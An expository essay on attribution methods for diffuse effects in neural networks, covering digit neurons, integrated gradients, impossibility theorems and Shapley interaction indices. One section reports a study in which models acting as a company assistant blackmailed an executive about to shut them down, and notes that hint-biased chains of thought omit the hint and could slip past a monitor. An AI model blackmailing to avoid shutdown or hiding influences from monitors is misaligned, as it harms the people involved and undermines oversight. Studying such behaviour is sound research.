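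The digit neurons do have an effect as groups, though. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on one addition problem and gave the neurons for a single digit the activations they had on another problem. If the problem is 347 + 231 = 578 and the units neurons get their values from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should change to 573. In Llama3-8B, the intended change happened in 51 percent of cases for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The rates for addition were lower in Llama3-70B, between 15 and 33.5 percent.

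Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a smaller core. They ranked neurons separately on symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama 3 models. The three rankings agreed most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format. In Llama3-8B, the shared core is therefore at most about 1,600 neurons across 16 layers. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of these errors in addition and subtraction. This is good evidence that the group is sufficient, but the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the result reveals little about what each neuron contributes.

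### A hint spread over a chain of reasoning

A diffuse effect can also be spread across sentences. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how a hint affects the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

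They then transplanted the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model received the plain question and the first sentence of the hinted reasoning, and completed the rest 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, until they had included all of the reasoning. The rate of the hinted answer usually climbed gradually as they added sentences. If a single sentence had carried the hint's influence, the rate should have jumped when that sentence was added. The bias was also subtle enough that the model, without the hint, didn't immediately backtrack. The word "Wait", with which reasoning models often begin to reconsider, appeared 30 percent less often in hinted reasoning than in unhinted reasoning.

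Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had picked chains that ended in the hinted answer. The evidence for a diffuse effect is that the rise was gradual. Resampling can also find more decisive sentences. In another experiment in the same paper, models playing a company's AI assistant blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down, and the sentences in which they formed a plan influenced the outcome more than most others.

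With 100 completions at each position, the standard error of a rate near 50 percent is 5 percentage points, and that of the difference between two neighbouring positions is about 7. If the rate climbs by 50 points over 50 sentences, the average step is one point, which is far too small to measure with that sample. Reducing the standard error of each step to one point would take about 5,000 completions per sentence. As with the noisy scores in the thousand-feature example, 100 completions are enough to detect the total rise but not to identify which sentences contribute to it.

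The steps add up to the total change by construction, but they are not independent contributions. The model wrote each sentence in response to the previous ones, so the tenth sentence may be persuasive only because of the fourth. A chain of thought also has far fewer than a thousand sentences. The effect is diffuse in that usually no single sentence accounts for a large share of it, though an unknown part may come from interactions between sentences. Macar and colleagues conclude that a monitor looking for a single lie in such reasoning may not find one, because the whole process is slightly skewed. Training data can also pass on a trait through many examples that each look harmless.

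Grouping sentences by content can reveal such an influence. In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé to suggest a different ethnicity and gender. They generated 500 chains of thought for each pairing of résumé and name, then clustered the sentences by meaning. On average, differences in which clusters appeared accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap in decisions between Black female and White male names, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning, so reading individual chains would probably not expose them.

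### How the task and the metric change the count

The criterion for success strongly affects how many parts appear to matter. In the thousand-feature example, just over half of the features make the outcome more likely than not, while bringing its probability within one percentage point of the full value takes 908. The stricter criterion less than doubles the count because all the contributions are equal. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, preserving about half of the probability mass takes ten times as many edges as preserving only the most likely token, another sign that real contributions are very uneven. A researcher who checks only whether the top answer survives will find a small circuit and may miss the many small contributions outside it.

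Accuracy can hide small contributions in the same way, because the model can lose many of them without changing its answer. The 29-point drop in the arithmetic study therefore doesn't measure a heuristic's share of the logit. Some heuristics may contribute a lot to answers that stay correct without them.

Comparing two logits can hide entire mechanisms. An earlier study used sentences in which the model must choose between two names, and measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this difference shows how the model chooses between the names but not why it predicts a name at all, since whatever causes that prediction raises both logits. In the Colosseum example, subtracting the logit of "Spain" from that of "Italy" would cancel most of the relation heads' contribution, and a researcher might conclude that the subject heads account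 for nearly all of the model's answer.

How much of the model is needed also depends on the input. Kervadec and colleagues found that some predictions needed only a small subgraph and others almost the whole model, and that the same predictions tended to need larger subgraphs across different models. The later paper reports the same pattern. Rare tokens needed larger subgraphs than common ones. Less certain predictions also needed larger subgraphs, although the correlation with uncertainty was modest, averaging 0.22 across models. Some behaviours are even more concentrated. Researchers have traced subject–verb agreement to circuits of neurons, and a single direction in activation space can control certain behaviours.

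## The completeness axiom: scores that add up to the output

However many parts an output depends on, the completeness axiom requires a method's scores to account for all of it:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N = f(x) − f(x′)

Here aᵢ is the score of feature i, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The equation needs the baseline term, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves with a model that outputs the same number, say 3, for every input. No feature affects the output, so any reasonable method gives every feature a score of zero. These scores sum to 0, which equals the output minus the baseline output (3 − 3) but not the output alone (3).

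### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the input does not satisfy the axiom. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature scores zero even though it raised the output by 1. Their method, integrated gradients, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline:

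aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The proof that these scores have the right total is short. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) is the baseline output and g(1) is the actual output. By the chain rule, the slope of g at any point is a sum with one term per feature:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores on the right. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′).

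In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, and they recommend checking that total. The check is useful but coarse when an effect is spread across many features. In the thousand-feature example, 5 percent of the total is 0.5, which is as much as 50 features contribute together.

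The same proof works for any smooth path between the two points, because the total depends only on where the path starts and ends. But the way the total is divided among the features depends on the path. For f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, if x₁ rises first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise, so x₂ gets the whole score of 1. If x₂ rises first, x₁ gets the whole score, and on the straight line each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averages over several paths can also do this. Shapley values are one such average, and they satisfy the axiom too.

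### Conservation rules

Two older methods produce scores with the right total by working backwards through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's value, called relevance, and distributes it one layer at a time. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron's value. If a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, they receive 2 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of the input features sum to f(x). One common variant adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, but this loses a little of the total.

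DeepLIFT applies the same idea to the difference between each neuron's activation on the input and its activation on the baseline. It distributes these differences across the input features so that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).

Neither rule determines a unique division. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function, but LRP and DeepLIFT score the inputs differently in each. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both because it uses only the function's gradients.

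### The thousand-feature example under the axiom

On the logit, integrated gradients gives each of the thousand features a score of 0.01, and the scores sum to 10. If we score the probability instead, the total change is 0.9866. All the features rise together along the straight line and have the same gradient at every point, so each gets a thousandth of that change, about 0.00099. The scores sum exactly to the change in output on both scales, but no single score stands out on either.

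Separate ablations, by contrast, add up to only about 7 percent of the change in probability, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at +5. Integrated gradients also covers the steep middle of the curve, so its scores are about 15 times larger and add up to the full change.

But the axiom constrains only the sum. A rule that gives every feature the same score, (f(x) − f(x′)) / N, satisfies it for every model. This rule happens to be right about the diffuse effect but is badly wrong about the concentrated one, where a single feature contributes 9 of the 10 units. A flat list of scores is therefore evidence of a diffuse effect only if the method would have produced an uneven list for a concentrated effect. Integrated gradients meets this condition, since in the concentrated case it gives the large feature 90 percent of the change, whether we score the logit or the probability.

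Nor does a correct total make a ranking trustworthy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" there describes the ranking, not the sum of the scores.)

### The impossibility theorems

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed a little. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing on such questions.

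They treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The user considers two ways the model might behave in a small interval around the feature's current value. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and decides whether to reject the null. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is a worst case over all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis.

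Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null at random 30 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which sum to 1. The theorem is that no decision rule based on the scores can raise that sum above 1. It requires that part of the baseline lie outside the interval and that the class of possible models be flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second condition.

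The proof changes a model's outputs at points away from the input. Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. By the completeness axiom, the feature's score must be f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls along the line 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature scores 1 in both, even though near the input A's output rises with x and B's falls.

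We can also change the score without changing the model near the input. If we bend model A between 0 and 0.9 so that it outputs 1 at the baseline, the score drops from 1 to 0. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because it lets us treat each term of a sum as a one-feature model.

These scores are all correct as contributions. In both A and B, moving the feature from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1. The error is to treat that contribution as a slope at the input.

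A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this for a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs in 25 to 50 percent of the models.

They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, with tasks such as credit approval and predicting the age of abalone, and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained 10 networks and scored 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the output. This showed them whether raising or lowering the feature would actually increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

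SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. So the problem also occurs outside contrived functions, though the experiments don't separate the effect of the axiom from other difficulties with image models.

The theorem does not apply to linear models. If the logit in the thousand-feature example is 0.01 times the sum of the activations, then each feature's score divided by its change in activation equals its slope everywhere. The theorem requires a nonlinearity, either inside the terms of a sum or in a function applied to the sum. The logistic function shows a mild form of the problem, since a score of 0.00099 overstates the effect of ablating one feature by a factor of 15 but still has the right sign.

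Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly instead. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to test whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. They count a change of more than 1 percent as an effect. Removing ten of our thousand features together lowers the probability by only 0.0007, so testing ten features at a time could miss a diffuse effect.

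### Tests on models that are additive by construction

If a model is a sum of known terms, we can compare an explainer's scores with those terms. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) makes this comparison for 2,000 synthetic formulas, such as x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄), and for sums of smooth curves or small neural networks trained on real data.

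To make the comparison fair, Carmichael and Scheirer compared each joint term in two features with the sum of the explainer's scores for those features. They also corrected for baselines. SHAP, for example, measures contributions relative to the average prediction, so they added the average back.

The table gives the results on real data as cosine distances between the vector of scores and the vector of true contributions. A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, and 1 means they are perpendicular. LIME and MAPLE fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input, and PDP averages the output over the other features' values.

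| Explainer | Six models of tabular data | Image model (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.000 to 0.003 | 0.049 |
| LIME | 0.062 to 0.949 | 0.253 |
| MAPLE | 0.270 to 0.962 | 0.318 |
| PDP | 0.278 to 0.821 | 0.660 |

SHAP was nearly exact on the tables, while the others were often far off. On the synthetic formulas, every explainer's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the joint terms. Carmichael and Scheirer answer their title question with a nuanced "no". SHAP's errors probably come from its approximation, since exact Shapley values, once grouped and corrected in this way, would match the true contributions of a sum.

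An explainer's total can also be accurate while its individual scores are not. On the credit-risk data, the rank correlation across explainers between the accuracy of the total and the accuracy of the individual scores was only 0.2 for one of the models.

Even SHAP's tiny cosine distances are weak evidence about diffuse effects, because cosine distance depends mostly on the largest terms. In the earlier case, one feature contributes 5 and 999 others share another 5. An explainer that scored the large feature correctly and gave the others zero would miss half of the effect, yet its cosine distance from the truth would be only 0.0005. Some explainers drop small terms by design. LIME, for example, can be set to keep only the features with the largest coefficients.

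In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained 200 networks on data generated from sums of 12 terms, four with each of the coefficients 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They then correlated each method's attribution scores with the true terms. Scores from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and methods based on Shapley values correlated with the true terms at all three effect strengths, and the Shapley-based methods tended to do best on the weak and medium effects. For continuous features, the correlations for plain gradients were scattered around zero.

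The match was closer for strong effects than for weak ones. Koenen and Wright expected this because a network has more trouble learning a weak effect from noisy data. The scores may therefore describe the network correctly even where they don't match the process that generated the data. Their weakest terms were a tenth the size of the strongest, in models with a dozen inputs. Neither study tested a sum with hundreds of small terms.

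### How the baseline changes every small score

A change of baseline can alter all the scores at once. In another example from Koenen and Wright, the output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ plus noise, and x₂ averages 2. Against a baseline of zero, x₂ gets a score of about 2 on average. Against a baseline of average values, its scores centre on zero, although the model depends on x₂ just as much.

In the thousand-feature example, suppose a feature's activation is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise. The table shows integrated gradients on the logit for four baselines, with the same input and model throughout.

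| Baseline | Scores | Total | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations zero | 0.01 each | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average activations, every feature active on 90% of inputs | 0.001 each | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average activations, half the features active on 10% of inputs and half on 90% | 0.009 or 0.001 | 5 | 610 |
| Another input that shares 990 of the active features | 0.01 for ten features, 0 for the rest | 0.1 | 10 |

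The completeness axiom holds in every row. But when the baseline is an average, rare features outrank common ones that have the same effect on the logit. When the baseline is a similar input, the diffuse effect nearly disappears, and ten features account for all of what remains.

This could easily happen by accident. If every scan in a sample came from the same make of scanner, a baseline averaged over that sample would contain the scanner's influence too. The features that respond to the scanner would then score about zero, however much they jointly affect the diagnosis. To detect an influence, a researcher needs a baseline that lacks it, which is hard to choose without already suspecting the influence.

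Baselines may also explain much of the disagreement between attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline can flip the sign of most features' integrated gradients scores. Koenen and Wright found in simulations that most methods produced roughly proportional scores after standard rescaling of the data, and they concluded that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement. Their data had no interactions or correlated features, though, and these could well cause further disagreement in real models.

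### The axiom as a bookkeeping rule

Defenders of the axiom can reply that it is an accounting rule and shouldn't be expected to predict the effect of small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues present it as a sanity check that the scores are reasonably comprehensive. They consider it most useful where the size of the output matters, as with an insurance premium, and less useful where only the top label matters. The mathematics of integrated gradients comes from economics, where it is used to divide a project's cost among its users so that their shares add up to the total. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) likewise describes the axiom as a complete accounting of the change in output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

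The reply is a good one, and it matters most for diffuse effects. When scores add up to a fixed total, we can sum them over any group of features and compare the result with the whole. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms together contributed 46 percent of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3 percent. Such a group total is informative even if every pair in the group has a tiny score. But we can compute it only if we keep the small scores, and pruning an attribution graph removes many of them.

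The scores also depend on choices that the axiom leaves open. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that dependence on the baseline is correct behaviour as long as researchers state their baseline and don't present the scores as the only possible ones. In the thousand-feature example, each feature scores 0.01 when the output is the logit and the baseline is zero, but other choices would give 0.00099 or 0.001.

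They propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attribution scores. Among other things, researchers should state which output they scored, what they counted as a feature, which baseline and path they used, how closely they approximated the exact scores, and whether they clipped or thresholded the scores before displaying them. The checklist does not include how much of the total fell below the threshold.

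## Shapley values and interaction indices

A feature's apparent contribution can depend on which other features are already present. The Shapley value averages this contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and the SHAP tool approximates it for machine-learning models.

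Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all the others are at the baseline. Put the n features in a random order and switch them on one at a time. The change in output when feature i switches on is its marginal contribution in that order, and its Shapley value is the average over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

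The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factorials give the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. Two are linearity and completeness (called efficiency in game theory). The other two are symmetry, which gives the same score to two features that always have the same effect, and the dummy axiom, which gives 0 to a feature that never changes the output.

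If the model is a sum, feature i adds cᵢ in every order, so its Shapley value is exactly cᵢ.

Shapley values alone can't show whether many small scores come from a sum or from a threshold, such as a majority vote. Suppose n is odd and the output is 1 if more than half of the voters are present, and 0 otherwise. If voters are added one at a time, the output changes only when the middle one arrives. Each voter is in the middle in 1/n of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/n. A function that simply adds 1/n for every voter present gives the same values. But with 1,001 voters all present, removing 400 lowers the sum by about 40 percent and doesn't change the vote.

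### The criticism by Huang and Marques-Silva

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raise a more basic objection in a series of papers that began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They argue that Shapley values can rank features wrongly even when calculated exactly, and conclude in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that the values are therefore not trustworthy as explanations.

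*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a small example of the problem. The model has two binary features, and both equal 1 in the input being explained.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ alone determines this prediction. SHAP usually defines v(S) as the average output over all inputs that match the actual one on the features in S. That average is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.25 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it after x₂ lowers the average by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it determines the prediction. Fixing x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it after x₁ changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25, which is the entire difference between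 the prediction and the 0.75 average.

Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the choice of v, not the Shapley value itself. Their replacement equals 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output or one close enough to it, and 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. They compared Shapley scores from the original v and from the replacement on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings of the top features.

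The usual scores are a reasonable answer to a question about averages. Someone who knew only that x₂ is 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the score of x₂ reflects this. But people who read SHAP scores often want to know what the prediction depended on.

The criticism doesn't apply to a pure sum, because each feature's marginal contribution is the same in every order and nothing can cancel. But the replacement for v doesn't make diffuse effects easier to see. If we ask what guarantees a positive logit in the thousand-feature example, the answer is any set of at least 501 features, so v becomes a majority vote and each feature gets a score of 0.001. In the concentrated case, the large feature alone raises the logit from −5 to +4, so it gets a score of 1. The other 999 features together add 1 to the logit, but each gets exactly 0 because the new scores leave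 out any contribution that never decides the outcome.

### Three ways to score an interaction

In the two-feature example, the contribution of x₁ changed by 0.5 depending on whether x₂ was already fixed. An interaction index reports this kind of dependence separately. For features i and j, and a set T of other features already present, the interaction is

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

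This is −0.5 in the example and zero whenever j adds the same amount with and without i. The interaction of three features is the change in δᵢⱼ when the third joins, and larger sets follow the same pattern. Since δ can differ for every T, an index must combine many values into one, and the three main indices do this differently.

The Shapley interaction index treats a set S as a single player that joins the others in a random order, and averages δ over the sets it could join:

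I(S) = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] × δ_S(T)

According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), the interaction index was first defined for pairs, and Grabisch extended it to larger sets in 1997. For a single feature, it equals the Shapley value. It keeps the symmetry, linearity and dummy axioms and adds a recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the score of a pair of features i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. The index does not satisfy completeness across all sets, because the single-feature scores already add up to the whole change in output.

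Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley–Taylor index to restore that axiom. The user chooses the largest set size to score, called the order. Each smaller set S gets δ_S(∅), the interaction of its features when no others are present. For sets of the largest size, the index averages δ_S(T) over random orderings of the features, where T contains the features that come before every member of S. The index also keeps symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. Its extra axiom prevents a joint effect of several features from counting towards a smaller set, unless that set is of the largest size scored.

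*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) treats scoring sets of features as curve fitting. It chooses scores for all sets up to a given order so that, for any group of features, the scores of the sets inside that group add up as nearly as possible to the group's output. The fit must be exact for the empty and full groups, which guarantees the completeness axiom. The squared error for a group of s features has a weight proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where n is the total number of features and C(n, s) is the number of groups of size s. Faith-Shap also keeps the other three Shapley axioms, and at order one it gives the ordinary Shapley values.

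### Majority-of-three

With three voters, the output is 1 if at least two are present. In each of the six possible orders, the second voter to arrive changes the output. Each voter is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

The interaction of two voters depends on the third. If the third is absent, δ = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the two can win only together. If the third is present, δ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one would be enough. The Shapley interaction index weights these cases equally, so each pair gets 0. Yet the function isn't additive, because two voters who each produce 0 alone produce 1 together. The interaction of all three is −1 − 1 = −2.

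The Shapley–Taylor index of order two gives each voter 0, because one voter alone achieves nothing. A pair's interaction is −1 in the one third of orders where the third voter comes before both of them, and 1 in the rest, so the pair's score is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−1) = 1/3.

For Faith-Shap of order two, let a be the score of each voter and b the score of each pair. The completeness axiom requires 3a + 3b = 1, so b = 1/3 − a. The fit predicts a for one voter, where the true value is 0, and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for two voters, where the true value is 1. The errors are a and 2/3 − a. They have equal weight, so the sum of their squares is smallest at a = 1/3, which makes b = 0.

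| Index | Each voter | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | – | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 0 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 1/3 | 0 | – | 1 |

To see why the indices disagree, let xᵢ be 1 if voter i is present and 0 otherwise. The function is then exactly

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

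An explanation of order two can't include the three-way term, so it has to assign that term's −2 to lower-order scores. Shapley–Taylor divides it equally among the pairs, lowering each pair's score from 1 to 1/3. Faith-Shap subtracts 1 from each pair's score and adds 1/3 to each voter's, a total change of −2. The Shapley interaction index counts the term more than once, in the scores of the voters, the pairs and the triple, and its scores sum to −1 although the output rose by 1.

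Dhamdhere and colleagues think their own result is the sensible one because no voter can do anything alone, so a majority vote consists entirely of interaction. They find it odd that the Shapley interaction index gives 0 to each pair of voters and −2 to the triple. With more voters, that index's total over all sets grows without limit and alternates in sign.

Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor scores single features only by what they do alone. In one of their examples, 11 people each contribute 1 to a task, but every pair loses 0.2 through poor cooperation, and anyone working alone produces nothing. A team of five produces 5 − 2 = 3, while all 11 produce 11 − 11 = 0. Shapley–Taylor of order two gives 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, which is much closer to the 1 and −0.2 used in the example.

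I find the objection persuasive for this example, but Faith-Shap's zeros for majority-of-three are no better as a sign of additivity.

 A column of zeros for the pairs can mean that a function is a sum, or that positive and negative interactions have cancelled.

### Sums and thresholds with a thousand features

For a pure sum, δ is zero for every pair of features, regardless of which other features are present. All three indices then give cᵢ to each feature and 0 to each pair. In the thousand-feature example, applying an interaction index to the logit adds 499,500 zeros to the thousand scores of 0.01, which does not make the list easier to read.

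A threshold creates real interactions between features, but the interaction scores are even more diffuse than the scores for single features. In a majority vote with 1,000 voters, the Shapley–Taylor index of order two gives zero to each single voter and 1/499,500, or about 0.000002, to each pair. The top 20 voters by Shapley value account for 2 percent of the outcome, while the top 20 pairs account for only 0.004 percent.

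The logistic function is a soft threshold, so the probability in the thousand-feature example behaves similarly. Switching on one feature alone raises the probability by 0.000067. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature that score and divides the remaining 93 percent of the total change among the pairs, at about 0.0000018 each. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair exactly 0. When the output depends only on how many features are present, this index equals the effect of the last feature added minus the effect of the first, divided by n − 1. The logistic curve is equally steep at −5 and +5, so the two effects cancel. So whether the example contains interactions depends on the choice of output (logit or probability) and index.

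### Searching for interactions at scale

A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, too many to test one at a time. Methods that enumerate every combination, such as *SHAP-IQ* (2023), become impractical beyond about 20 features. Newer methods avoid enumeration by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) writes the model's output on masked inputs as a sum of Fourier terms. Each term corresponds to a set of features, and its sign depends on whether an odd or even number of them are masked. SPEX assumes that nearly all the terms have coefficients close to zero and that those with large coefficients involve few features, usually fewer than five.

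SPEX searches by choosing masks that sort the coefficients into 256 bins, and it does this three times with different random groupings. From the model's outputs, it can compute only the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If a bin contains a single large coefficient, SPEX uses further masks based on an error-correcting code to identify the features that coefficient belongs to. It then subtracts the coefficient from its bins in the other groupings, which may leave another large coefficient alone in a bin, and repeats the process.

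Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with inputs of up to about 1,000 features. It predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs up to 20 percent better than methods that score features individually. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods give separate positive scores to "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identifies their effect as a pair. SPEX requires many runs of the model, roughly 20,000 for an input with 100 features.

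*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs by about a factor of ten by adding a second assumption, that when a large interaction involves several features, smaller sets of those features usually have large coefficients too. In 20 examples each from a review task and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80 percent of the subsets checked. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees, which are good at learning such hierarchies, to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. On test inputs with 60 to 512 features, its explanations predicted the model's outputs about 15 to 25 percent better than a sparse linear model did.

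Butler and colleagues also applied the method to the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured accuracy on history questions with 5,000 random subsets of heads and used the results to decide which heads to remove. The pruned models were more accurate than those pruned with a linear model. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in deeper layers.

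ProxySHAP is the most recent of these methods. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested it on 54 datasets in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It also fits trees, but calculates their interactions exactly and much faster, and it had lower errors than ProxySPEX. It can handle more than 1,000 features. An optional correction removes the bias that arises when the trees don't match the model, but becomes noisy for large inputs. For sets of up to k features out of n, the number of runs should be well above n^(k−1). With 1,000 features, that means well over 1,000 runs for pairs and well over a million for triples.

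### When the interactions are not sparse

Several studies support the sparsity assumption. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions closely reproduce a language model's output on all masked versions of an input. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds across several models and datasets that most interactions are close to zero. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which interactions should be sparse, including that the model does not rely on interactions among very many features.

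But a small share of all possible interactions can still be a large number. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and 3 percent of those is about 31. The thousand-feature example has only 1,000 non-zero terms out of 2^1000 subsets, so it is very sparse by this standard. For a diffuse effect, the number of terms matters more than the share. The best evidence on that number comes from Butler and colleagues, who found that about 200 coefficients predicted the output as well as the full set of coefficients from their trees, even for reviews of 256 to 512 words. The sentiment of a typical review is therefore probably not spread over thousands of interactions. However, they compared the 200 coefficients only with the trees, so the result leaves out any diffuse part that the trees failed to learn.

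Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity, and the thousand-feature example suggests how. Its logit has 1,000 Fourier coefficients of equal size, about four for each of the 256 bins. Only about 6 percent of them would be alone in a bin in at least one of the three groupings, so the search would stall early. Doubling the number of bins should fix this, and for a pure sum an ordinary linear regression would need only 1,001 runs. But even if every coefficient were recovered, keeping the top 200 would explain only 20 percent of the variance.

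More computing power helps little with a hard threshold. In a large majority vote, the single-voter terms explain about 64 percent of the variance over random masks, and the rest is spread over millions of triples and larger sets, each with a tiny coefficient. Tree-based methods have a similar difficulty because they give an interaction a non-zero score only if its features appear together on one path through a tree. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees also do worse when interactions are few but not hierarchical, such as when ten random sets of five features have effects but their subsets have none.

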